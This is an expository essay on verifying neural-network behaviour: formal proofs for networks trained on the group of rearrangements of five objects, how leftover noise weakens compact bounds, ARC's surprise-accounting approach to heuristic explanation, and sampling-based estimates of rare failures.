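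The network receives x and y and has to name xy, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Once we merge the matrices on each side of that layer, the whole computation is

logit of z = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

Neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. If the sum is positive, the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each candidate answer z by an amount proportional to the sum.

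### Matrices or cosets

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. One representation of S₅ uses the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates in the same way as the five objects. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so one dimension is redundant, and removing it leaves the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation. The sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard and sign representations are both irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations.

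According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and then multiplies that product by the matrix that undoes each candidate z. The logit of z is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that stay in place. If z is correct, undoing it returns all five objects to their original places, so the trace is 4. For any other z, at most three objects end up where they started, so the trace is at most 2.

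In a close study of one network, the traces for just the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance of its logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of xy raised the loss, the error score that training reduces, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that random guessing would give. This is good evidence that the matrix of xy is present in the hidden layer, but it doesn't show how the neurons multiply matrices when they can only add and apply ReLU.

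Stander and colleagues looked at the values each neuron receives before ReLU and noticed that most neurons only ever receive a few different ones. In one of their examples, the number for x depends only on which object x brings to place 1, and the number for y depends only on where y puts the object from place 5:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if x brings the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
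| Value if y moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel when x moves the object from the place where y put it, which happens exactly when xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If the neuron is active, xy doesn't make this move, so the network can favour answers that don't make it.

The 24 rearrangements that bring a particular object to place 1 form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. Here the subgroup consists of the rearrangements that keep the object in place 1 where it is. Stander and colleagues found coset patterns in nearly all neurons of 128 networks trained on S₅, though often with other subgroups. They argued that the representations Chughtai and colleagues had seen are a by-product of these patterns, because a function that is constant on cosets is built from only some of the representations.

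They tested their account by altering the networks in ways that should matter only if the neurons work by cancellation, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset method, because 53 is prime and so the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and {0}.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
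|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU(x) with \|x\| | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

Every change has an effect in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues considered the improvement from replacing ReLU with |x| especially strong evidence for the coset account, because the matrix account doesn't predict it. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement without cosets. The contributions from the x/2 part of ReLU cancel, so switching to |x| roughly doubles the logits. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results are only weak evidence for it.

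### One list of values for every neuron

Wu and colleagues accept both sets of observations about single neurons and add a description of how the neurons fit together. For each representation ρ that the network uses, they find a small set of vectors that the group permutes, which they call a ρ-set. The ρ-set for the standard representation consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and up to scaling its weights are

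l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a,  r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

For the standard representation, the vector a amounts to a list of five values. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron for the pair "from place 5 to place 1", the values are 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. Wu and colleagues find that all 25 pairs of places have one or more neurons, that all these neurons use the same list a, and that the total weight is the same for every pair. The output weights also follow the pattern. The neuron for "from place 5 to place 1" lowers the logits of the answers that make this move and slightly raises the others.

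Adding up the 25 contributions shows why the network gets the right answer. For any candidate z, there is exactly one rearrangement w that we could insert between y and x to get z instead of xy, namely w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Apart from a constant, the sum simplifies to

logit of z = −Σₛ ReLU[a(w(s)) − a(s)]

Here s runs over the five places, and w moves the object in s to w(s). The network penalises a candidate for each object that w moves to a place with a higher value in the list.

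| What w does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so z is correct | 0 |
| Swaps the places with values 4 and 2 | 2 |
| Swaps the places with values 4 and −4 | 8 |
| Reverses the order of all five | 12 |

Unless w does nothing, it moves at least one object to a higher value, so every wrong answer gets a penalty. With these values, the smallest penalty is 2.

The formula depends on x, y and z only through w. For any input, the 120 candidates correspond to the 120 possible rearrangements w, so the network always produces the same 120 logits, but assigns them to different answers. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin on every input. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Because of it, running the idealised network on one input shows whether it is right on all 14,400.

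Their account also explains something unrelated to proofs, which is why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and found that they learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 pairs for the first and 100 for the second. The only six-dimensional representation would need 400 pairs, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

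### Checking the real network

Real networks only approximate this pattern, so the proof must allow for the difference. An automated procedure first labels each neuron with a representation, a ρ-set and a pair of vectors, and the verifier receives these labels as the explanation. It checks that the group permutes each proposed ρ-set, that a is the same for all neurons in a circuit, and that all pairs have equal weight. It then builds the idealised network and, for each input, compares that network's margin with a limit on how far the real logits could differ from the idealised ones. Because of bi-equivariance, a single run gives the margin for all 14,400 inputs.

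The verifier's main work is calculating the limit separately for each input. Comparing all 120 logits every time would take as long as brute force, so it runs only the hidden layer and estimates the rest. Errors in the output weights can't change a logit by more than the length of the error vector times the length of the activation vector. The verifier computes the largest error-vector length over all answers once and reuses it for every input. It treats errors in the activations the same way and adds the largest error in the bias. It calculates the difference exactly only for the correct answer.

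For a group with |G| elements and a network with m neurons, brute force takes time proportional to m × |G|³, and the verifier m × |G|². Wu and colleagues ran both on 100 networks trained on S₅. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and found an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Its average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%, because it proved nothing for many of the others.

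They also wrote a verifier for the coset account. It averages each neuron's weights over the cosets and assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify, including how large a neuron's input is when the two values don't cancel. It has the same growth formula as the ρ-set verifier, but it guaranteed 0% for every network. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the allowance for their difference from the real networks was always larger. The coset account leaves out the output bias, which turned out to be large, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks without one, but the guarantee was still 0%.

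They report no separate verifier for the matrix account, which treats the step from ρ(x) and ρ(y) to ρ(xy) as a black box. The obvious way to confirm that step is to run the hidden layer on every input and examine the outputs.

This clear ranking measures how complete the explanations are, not which of them are true. All 100 networks, including those for which no verifier could prove anything, have the properties that the two earlier papers reported. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights has both properties exactly when it has the form they describe for a single neuron. Their verifier's proof depends on two things they added, the shared list a and the complete set of pairs. The comparison is also slightly uneven because they wrote the verifier for the rival account themselves. A defender of the coset account might find a more efficient way to turn it into a proof, though that proof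 would probably need further facts about how the neurons combine.

### The networks without a guarantee

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds depart from the explanation in two ways. In some, the list a differs between neurons. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a worse solution. Others lack neurons for some of the pairs. A wrong answer can then receive only part of its penalty, and the size of that part depends on the input, so one check no longer covers all inputs. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

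By their count, 45 of the 100 networks had at least one of these defects. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire average of 50.4% across the 100 networks, so the defective ones contributed practically nothing. All 55 fitted the explanation, but only 45 of them reached 95%. The averages imply that the remaining ten had a mean guarantee between 54% and 77%.

| S₅ networks | Number | Guarantee |
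|---|---|---|
| Fit the explanation, certified | 45 | At least 95% |
| Fit the explanation, not certified | 10 | 54% to 77% on average |
| Don't fit the explanation | 45 | About 0% |

Part of this apparently excellent match between understanding and provability follows from the proof's own requirements. The proof needs a constant a and a complete set of pairs, so a network that badly violates these conditions was bound to fail. The researchers also looked for defects after they had seen which networks failed. In the main results of the earlier version, Wu and colleagues counted 38 defective networks instead of 45, which left 17 that fitted but fell short of 95%. The average guarantee for fitting networks was only 82.3%, though the number of certified networks was the same.

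For the ten in the middle, the bound doesn't show what went wrong. The real weights may be too far from the ideal ones, or the verifier's limit on the difference may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that all the neurons' errors add up in the most harmful way. The labels may also be poor. Wu and colleagues describe the clustering that assigns neurons to vectors as the most fragile part of the procedure. They ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound, which is legitimate because the verifier is sound.

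The researchers say they discovered that they didn't understand some of the networks when they tried and failed to prove things about them. Those networks were highly accurate and passed every test for the patterns in the earlier papers.

The explanation fits fewer of the networks trained on other groups. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₄, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and 100 on A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They obtained useful bounds for some networks on each group, but the explanation didn't fit 48% of the S₄ networks and 78% of the A₅ networks. Missing pairs were a more common problem than for S₅, and the researchers observe that pairs are missing more often in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. They gave the A₅ networks 256 neurons to make room for more pairs, but this hardly helped.

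The proofs give no meaningful bound on the loss, even for S₅. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, but the loss also depends on how far ahead it is, and the estimate of the logits is too rough to bound that margin.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved part of the explanation for networks that use x² in place of ReLU and train on every pair of inputs. They showed that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), and that its input and output weights line up much as Wu and colleagues had observed. They also showed how the neurons combine for groups in which order doesn't matter. For groups like S₅, their result covers only individual neurons, so it doesn't explain why many networks share one list a and include every pair,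 or why others don't.

### How much a threefold saving is worth

Brute force, which requires no understanding of the network, provides a baseline. In 0.75 seconds, it would check about 34% of the inputs and guarantee about 34%. For the same work, the verifier guarantees 95% or more on the 45 certified networks. Its average over all 100 networks is only moderately above the baseline, and on the networks that don't fit, it does worse than brute force.

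The factor of three is hard to interpret. The growth formulas differ by a factor of |G|, which is 120 for S₅, yet the measured saving is much smaller. Wu and colleagues measured elapsed time on a laptop processor, so the figure also depends on fixed overhead and on how efficiently each program uses the hardware. If both times followed their formulas, moving to the 720 rearrangements of six objects with the same number of neurons would increase the saving from a factor of three to about eighteen. Wu and colleagues didn't run this test, and the A₅ results suggest that the explanation may not fit networks on other groups equally well.

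The saving also comes only from not computing the 120 logits for each input. The verifier still goes through every input, which leaves about 1.8 million multiplications. The merged network has about 46,000 weights, so a proof that read each weight and each input once would need only about 60,000 steps. The current proof is therefore still far from meeting Gross's standard for a deep explanation. Wu and colleagues derive a cruder estimate that avoids going through the pairs of inputs, but the guarantees they report use the finer estimate.

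Running time therefore played little part in ranking the explanations. The running times of the verifiers for cosets and ρ-sets grow by the same formula, so the ranking depended on how much accuracy each verifier could guarantee. The limit on computing time still mattered because, given enough time, either verifier could have computed the exact accuracy by brute force, without using its explanation.

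Researchers still disagree about these networks. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, an abstract for a talk at the Fields Institute, proposes another unifying explanation, in which the seemingly conflicting circuits all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. If someone turned this explanation into a verifier, they could run it on the same 100 networks, including the 45 that nobody has yet explained well enough to certify.

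## Why leftover noise makes short proofs weak

Ten of the networks that combine rearrangements fitted the explanation but still got poor guarantees, possibly because the verifier assumes that all the neurons' errors add up in the most harmful way. Every compact proof has to make a similar worst-case assumption about the parts of a network that its explanation leaves out, even if those parts do nothing.

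Suppose an explanation is off by 0.01 in each of 10,000 places. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 100. If each is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A total above 5 would be rarer than one in a million. But someone who knows only how large the errors are can't prove any limit below 100. Computing the exact total takes 10,000 steps, and in a network the errors usually depend on the input, so each input needs its own sum.

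Gross and colleagues call such leftovers "structureless noise", meaning small parts of a computation with no known pattern. They consider this noise a key obstacle to short proofs.

### Four small remainders

In the networks that find the largest number, the attention table almost entirely reflects a single scale of size, and deleting the rest seems to do no harm. The table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the last number, Q, K, and the embeddings of the numbers it might attend to. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into its strongest pieces and a weak remainder, which turns the product into a sum of 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one of the strongest pieces, which are simple enough for the program to compute those terms exactly with little computation. The last term is the product of the four remainders.

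The proof needs a limit on how far this last term can shift the attention score of one number relative to another. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to find one for the network they studied most closely. For comparison, increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its score. In the table, v is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the internal vectors.

| Method | Work grows as | Limit on the shift | Steps on the scale |
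|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | v² × d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then use the row-difference trick | v × d² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Find the largest singular value of the whole product | v × d² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the largest singular value of each remainder and multiply the four | v × d² | 43 | 6 |
| Use the row-difference trick at every stage | v × d | 97 | 14 |
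| Find the Frobenius norm of each remainder and multiply the four | v × d | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 30 on how much the product of the four matrices can stretch a vector, but the product actually stretches no vector more than 7.6 times. It would reach the bound only if each matrix turned the vector into exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, takes less computation than the largest singular value but gives a much looser bound, because it includes the stretching in every direction.

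Each entry in the product of the remainders is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, one for each route through the four matrices. As with the 10,000 errors, most of these terms cancel. Multiplying the matrices out captures this cancellation because it adds the terms with their signs. The row-difference trick drops the signs, so it loses the cancellation at each stage where it is used. Using it once overstates the shift about threefold, and using it at all three stages overstates it 52-fold, so each stage multiplies the overstatement by three or four. Ten more stages at this rate would multiply the limit by up to another million, even if the real noise stayed small.

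With the limit of 5.67 and a low-compute estimate for the direct path, the proof guarantees 63.5% for this network, but with the limit of 97 it guarantees only 29.3%. To be safe against a shift of 14 steps, the largest number has to lead all the others by more than 14, plus another step or two to get most of the attention. Only about a third of all sequences have a lead of 16 or more, which roughly matches the guarantee. With the limit of 2,732, the proof would be useless, because the whole scale from 0 to 63 spans only about 440 and no lead would be large enough.

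For these networks, one can simply multiply the matrices out. That makes the proof longer, but not by much. It is no way out for deep networks, where nonlinear layers lie between the matrices. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how the errors then build up from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer, ten layers can multiply an early error by up to 1,024. A real error would rarely lie in the direction that every layer magnifies most, but the proof has to cover that case.

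### Is anything left to understand?

Researchers who prove a poor bound may have misunderstood the network, or they may understand it well but be unable to prove that the leftover noise is harmless. A poor bound alone therefore doesn't show how well they understand the network.

In his February 2024 slides, Gross took the first view, that failing to shorten a proof implies a lack of mechanistic understanding. He defended a version of it to Filan with an analogy. To explain how a person grows, he said, one has to describe the processes of growth and also find every poison that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like it, even though some poisons are lethal in tiny doses. He thinks interpretability researchers spend a lot of time on the structure present in a network and very little on why harmful behaviour is absent.

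Filan objected that neuroscientists don't work this way. They report having found Broca's area, a brain region involved in speech, without proving that nothing else can influence it. Gross conceded that this may be enough for someone who wants to know how a behaviour is possible. But he thinks someone who wants to establish that a particular mechanism produces the behaviour in a particular network also has to account for everything that could interfere.

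The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, drew the opposite conclusion. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper in 2024, calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

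ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes the signal to a curve detector in a later layer. The weights between the two neurons make the connection easy to see. But to guarantee that the later neuron responds, one would have to prove that no other neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one, and ARC considers this reasonable.

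The same difficulty occurs in mathematics. The digits of π look random, so we would expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but ARC listed this among the facts whose proof was then considered out of reach. It also listed the Collatz conjecture (about a simple rule for halving or tripling whole numbers), the behaviour of some cryptographic hash functions, and the spread of a gas through a room. All of these seem to hold because no hidden pattern prevents them, and the absence of a pattern is hard to prove. Few people would say that mathematicians misunderstand the digits of π because they can't prove how often zero occurs.

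In an appendix, Gross and colleagues tested whether an undiscovered pattern keeps the attention noise small. They replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers from the same distribution, multiplied them out, and repeated this 100 times. If such a pattern existed, the random numbers should produce larger shifts than the real network. Their shifts were smaller, averaging about 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 1.85 in the real network. So the noise probably stays small for the same reason that random numbers would, with no hidden cancellation left to discover, and the loose bound mostly reflects the difficulty of proving that the noise is small.

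The real value is still four standard deviations above the random average, so the noise has some structure. The errors are larger for large numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect this comes from the training data, because when the largest number in a sequence is high, it is usually well above the others and a little noise does no harm. Treating the remainders as purely random would have underestimated the shift by almost 30%. That would hardly matter in this network, but it shows that assuming no structure can make the estimate too low, which is the unsafe direction.

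The networks for modular addition fit Gross's view better. Their integration errors cancel several times better than chance would predict, so the loose bound did reflect something the researchers had not understood. Because a loose bound can come from either leftover noise or a gap in understanding, researchers need a second test, such as the comparison with random numbers, before they can use the bound to grade an explanation.

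Noise affects the length of a proof as well as its bound. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, while checking the idealised network takes very little work. He no longer treats every error as a gap in understanding. In the crosscoder project, he wanted to ignore the errors that come from passing bounds through the layers, which he called uninteresting because they mostly reflect the difference between the worst case and the random case. He wanted to keep only those that show what the crosscoder has missed. Gross and colleagues had already speculated in their paper that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up, which is close to ARC's position.

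### Making the network easier to prove things about

One remedy is to fine-tune the network, training it further to suppress the noise until a proof becomes possible. In March 2025, Gross was advising projects that take this approach. It would also help to settle the disagreement. If the bound improved greatly while the main mechanism stayed the same, the original explanation was probably adequate and only the noise had weakened the bound. However, the proof would apply only to the altered network.

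*Interactions between crosscoder features* changes the description without changing the network. Its proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to the strongest feature that reaches it, and counts the other features as possible errors. In an ordinary crosscoder for the small story-writing model, the strongest feature makes up only 30% of the total on average. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for features that share a neuron.

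This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduces the network's activity, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. With a mild penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovers, compared with 10% without the penalty. But the stronger penalty that gave an 80% share halved the performance that the full description recovers in that layer.

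Even so, the bound for the whole model remains vacuous. The researchers expect that dividing up the errors in other ways would help but make the proofs longer.

There is better evidence that one can remove a lot of noise from a language model without harming it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in 2026, studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers wrote out the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs as about 331 million "virtual weights". Many of these exist only because the model has to pass all its connections through vectors of length 256. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

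Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But it would be hard to turn this into a short proof. The loss is an average over data, not a guarantee. Size doesn't distinguish harmful weights from helpful ones, because both occur at every size. And even after the 70% deletion, about 99 million virtual weights remain, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model, so a proof that used each of them once would be much longer than one that used each original parameter once.

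Fine-tuning also can't remove all noise, because some of it is a side effect of circuits that are useful elsewhere in the network. For these cases, Gross suggests derandomisation, which replaces an arrangement that happens to work with one that works for a provable reason. For example, random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so they barely interfere with one another. But confirming this for a particular set of vectors requires comparing every pair, and 50,000 vectors make about 1.25 billion pairs. Gross said that a faster general method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If the vectors instead followed a systematic rule, a theorem about the rule could bound all the overlaps at once.

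Derandomisation might even help with the copying table, the part of the largest-number proof that nobody could shorten. But Gross presented it as an idea and had no results.

He thinks changes of this kind might be worth it when the stakes are extremely high, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs that way. But he doesn't expect proofs much shorter than brute-force ones for models that weren't trained to be easier to interpret.

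### Checking the noise at random

Filan proposed giving up certainty only about the noise. Instead of computing every entry in the product of the remainders, one could compute a random sample and check that they are all small. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the product has 2.5 billion entries, so checking a few thousand would avoid nearly all the work. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it. But he pointed out that several paths through a network can share the same matrices, so it isn't obvious how to combine the estimates for different paths.

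Random checks measure typical behavior well but often miss rare exceptions. If one entry in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would include no harmful entries about 90% of the time. This matters little for average accuracy, since each entry affects only a small share of the inputs, but it matters when a rare failure could be disastrous.

Allowing sampling also changes the baseline for comparison, from brute force over every input to running the whole network on a few thousand random ones. A partly random proof of average accuracy would save far less work relative to this new baseline than relative to brute force, so its length would be weaker evidence of how well anyone understands the network.

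Gross imagines researchers proving what they can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the rest. ARC goes further and starts the whole explanation from the assumption of randomness. An explanation of this kind needs a measure of quality other than proof length.

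## Counting surprise in bits instead of proof steps

Guessing that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because the digits look random is an example of what ARC calls a heuristic explanation. A heuristic explanation is a best guess made by assuming that a system has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. If somebody points out more structure, the guess changes. A proof never has to change, because it already covers every structure the system might have, but that is also why leftover noise weakens it so much.

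A heuristic explanation gives an estimate instead of a bound, so bound tightness can't be part of its score. ARC scores it by "surprise accounting", which measures how surprising a fact remains for someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of ten bits. The surprise of the explanation is the amount of coincidence in it, such as checks that came out right for no known reason. The surprise of the fact given the explanation is how unlikely the fact would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation.

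ARC likens the two terms to proof length and bound tightness. A longer proof can guarantee a higher accuracy, but proof length is measured in computing steps and accuracy in percentage points, so there is no common score for comparing a short proof with a loose bound to a long proof with a tight one. ARC's two terms both measure surprise in bits, so they can be added.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

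ARC's worked example is a circuit with three kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves, and some of the wires have NOT gates on them. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input.

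There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so getting TRUE for all 256 carries 256 bits of surprise.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Each output then has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, so all 256 outputs together have 106.25 bits. The last gate could equally have been an AND, so this explanation also contains one bit of coincidence, for a total of 107.25 bits.

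The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. Two matching gates preserve this opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and on average destroy it if they are the same kind. The explanation so far doesn't specify which gates are AND and which are OR, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers and ends at −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE, which now has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219. It outputs TRUE with a probability of 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits for the 256 outputs. The pattern itself adds one bit of surprise for each of the 15 pairs,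 so the total barely changes, to 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE. This pattern adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and leaves nothing unexplained.

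| What the explanation contains | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is also a proof, but the two before it are not. The pattern of NOT gates is an essential part of the answer, but by itself it takes 15 bits to state and saves only 15.08. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically by adjusting the free parameters of a general-purpose explanation step by step until the total surprise is as low as possible. A search that keeps only clear improvements might discard the NOT pattern before finding the pattern that makes it useful.

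### Coincidences instead of symbols

The formula closely resembles the two-part code, L(H) + L(D|H). The second terms are the same, since both are the logarithm of how improbable the data are under the hypothesis, but the first terms differ. "The output is always TRUE" takes very few symbols and leaves nothing unexplained, so it is a much shorter code for the 256 outputs than the De Morgan explanation. In surprise accounting, however, its total is 256 bits, the same as with no explanation, because anyone who relies on it has to check 256 outputs, each of which could have been FALSE. Counting these coincidences keeps out bare assertions, just as the soundness requirement keeps a bare statement of the accuracy from counting as a proof.

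ARC also compares the total with the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models with different numbers of adjustable parameters. For a model with k parameters and n data points, half the criterion, converted to bits, is

(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/P)

P is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The first term depends on how precisely the data determine the parameters. With n data points, one can usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. That leaves roughly √n possible values, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ n bits. For the string with 200 ones scattered among 1,000 bits, the proportion of ones takes about five bits under this criterion, compared with ten under the simpler code. The criterion adds the same number of bits for every parameter, whereas surprise accounting adds more for a less likely coincidence.

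### When a lookup table is good enough

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. If the answers have no pattern, no explanation has a lower total of length plus remaining surprise, and ARC accepts the table as a good enough explanation. If the network instead works out its answers from a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a much lower total.

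To judge whether a better explanation could exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Selecting one possibility in 2ᵇ takes b bits of optimisation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it to get the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. This fixes 23 binary choices that would otherwise be random: 15 about NOT gates, seven about AND and OR gates in the bottom half, and one about the final gate. The best explanation also has 23 bits of surprise, so there is no more structure to find, barring a coincidence.

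Proof length offers no such stopping point. Gross and colleagues could not tell whether they fully understood the copying table in their networks or had missed a pattern in it. A total surprise far above the bits of optimisation would suggest that they had missed something. But they would first have to work out how many bits of optimisation went into the table, which is much harder for a trained network than for a circuit you built yourself.

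### The largest number, estimated

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average, for networks that are right 99.92% of the time. ARC reports that its heuristic estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. This suggests that most of the 4.6-point gap comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions rather than a mistake about how the network works.

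It is weaker evidence that the explanation is good, because someone who knew nothing about the network and guessed 100% would be wrong by only 0.08 points. A harder test is whether a method's estimates track the accuracy as the network changes. ARC has since adopted such a test for other networks, adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially and averaging the squared error of the estimates over many noisy versions.

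### Sampling needs no understanding either

Anyone who gives up certainty can also estimate the accuracy by running the network on random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the accuracy on N random inputs exceeds the true accuracy by t or more:

chance ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

For a margin of one percentage point and a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, N is about 69,000, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Limiting errors in both directions takes about 72,500. If brute force takes a minute, the sample takes about a quarter of a second. The inequality holds for any accuracy, but near 100% the margin it gives is much wider than the typical error. For a network that is right 99.92% of the time, the typical error of a sample this size is about 0.01 points.

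Sampling compares favorably with the compact proofs. A program that stores the network's tables needs roughly 600 operations per sequence, so 69,000 runs take about 41 million operations, close to the cubic proof's 34 million. A sample of that size would typically establish an accuracy of at least 98.9%, with a one-in-a-million risk of error, while the cubic proof establishes 95.3% with no risk of error. The sample also doesn't have to grow with the number of possible inputs, so 69,000 runs are still enough for sequences of twenty numbers, where the cubic proof guarantees only 88.4%.

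Sampling is much worse at rare events, and 69,000 runs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares most about this case because it wants to estimate the chance that an AI system does something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes ARC's plan to then train the system to make that estimate as low as possible.

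Understanding how a catastrophe could happen can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

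### Keeping up with sampling

In the same post, ARC conjectures that an explanation can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Any network should have an explanation about the same size as its weights or smaller that lets an estimator calculate the network's average output efficiently. In the time N runs take, up to a constant factor, the estimator should achieve a squared error no larger than the variance of the output divided by N, which is the expected squared error from averaging N random runs.

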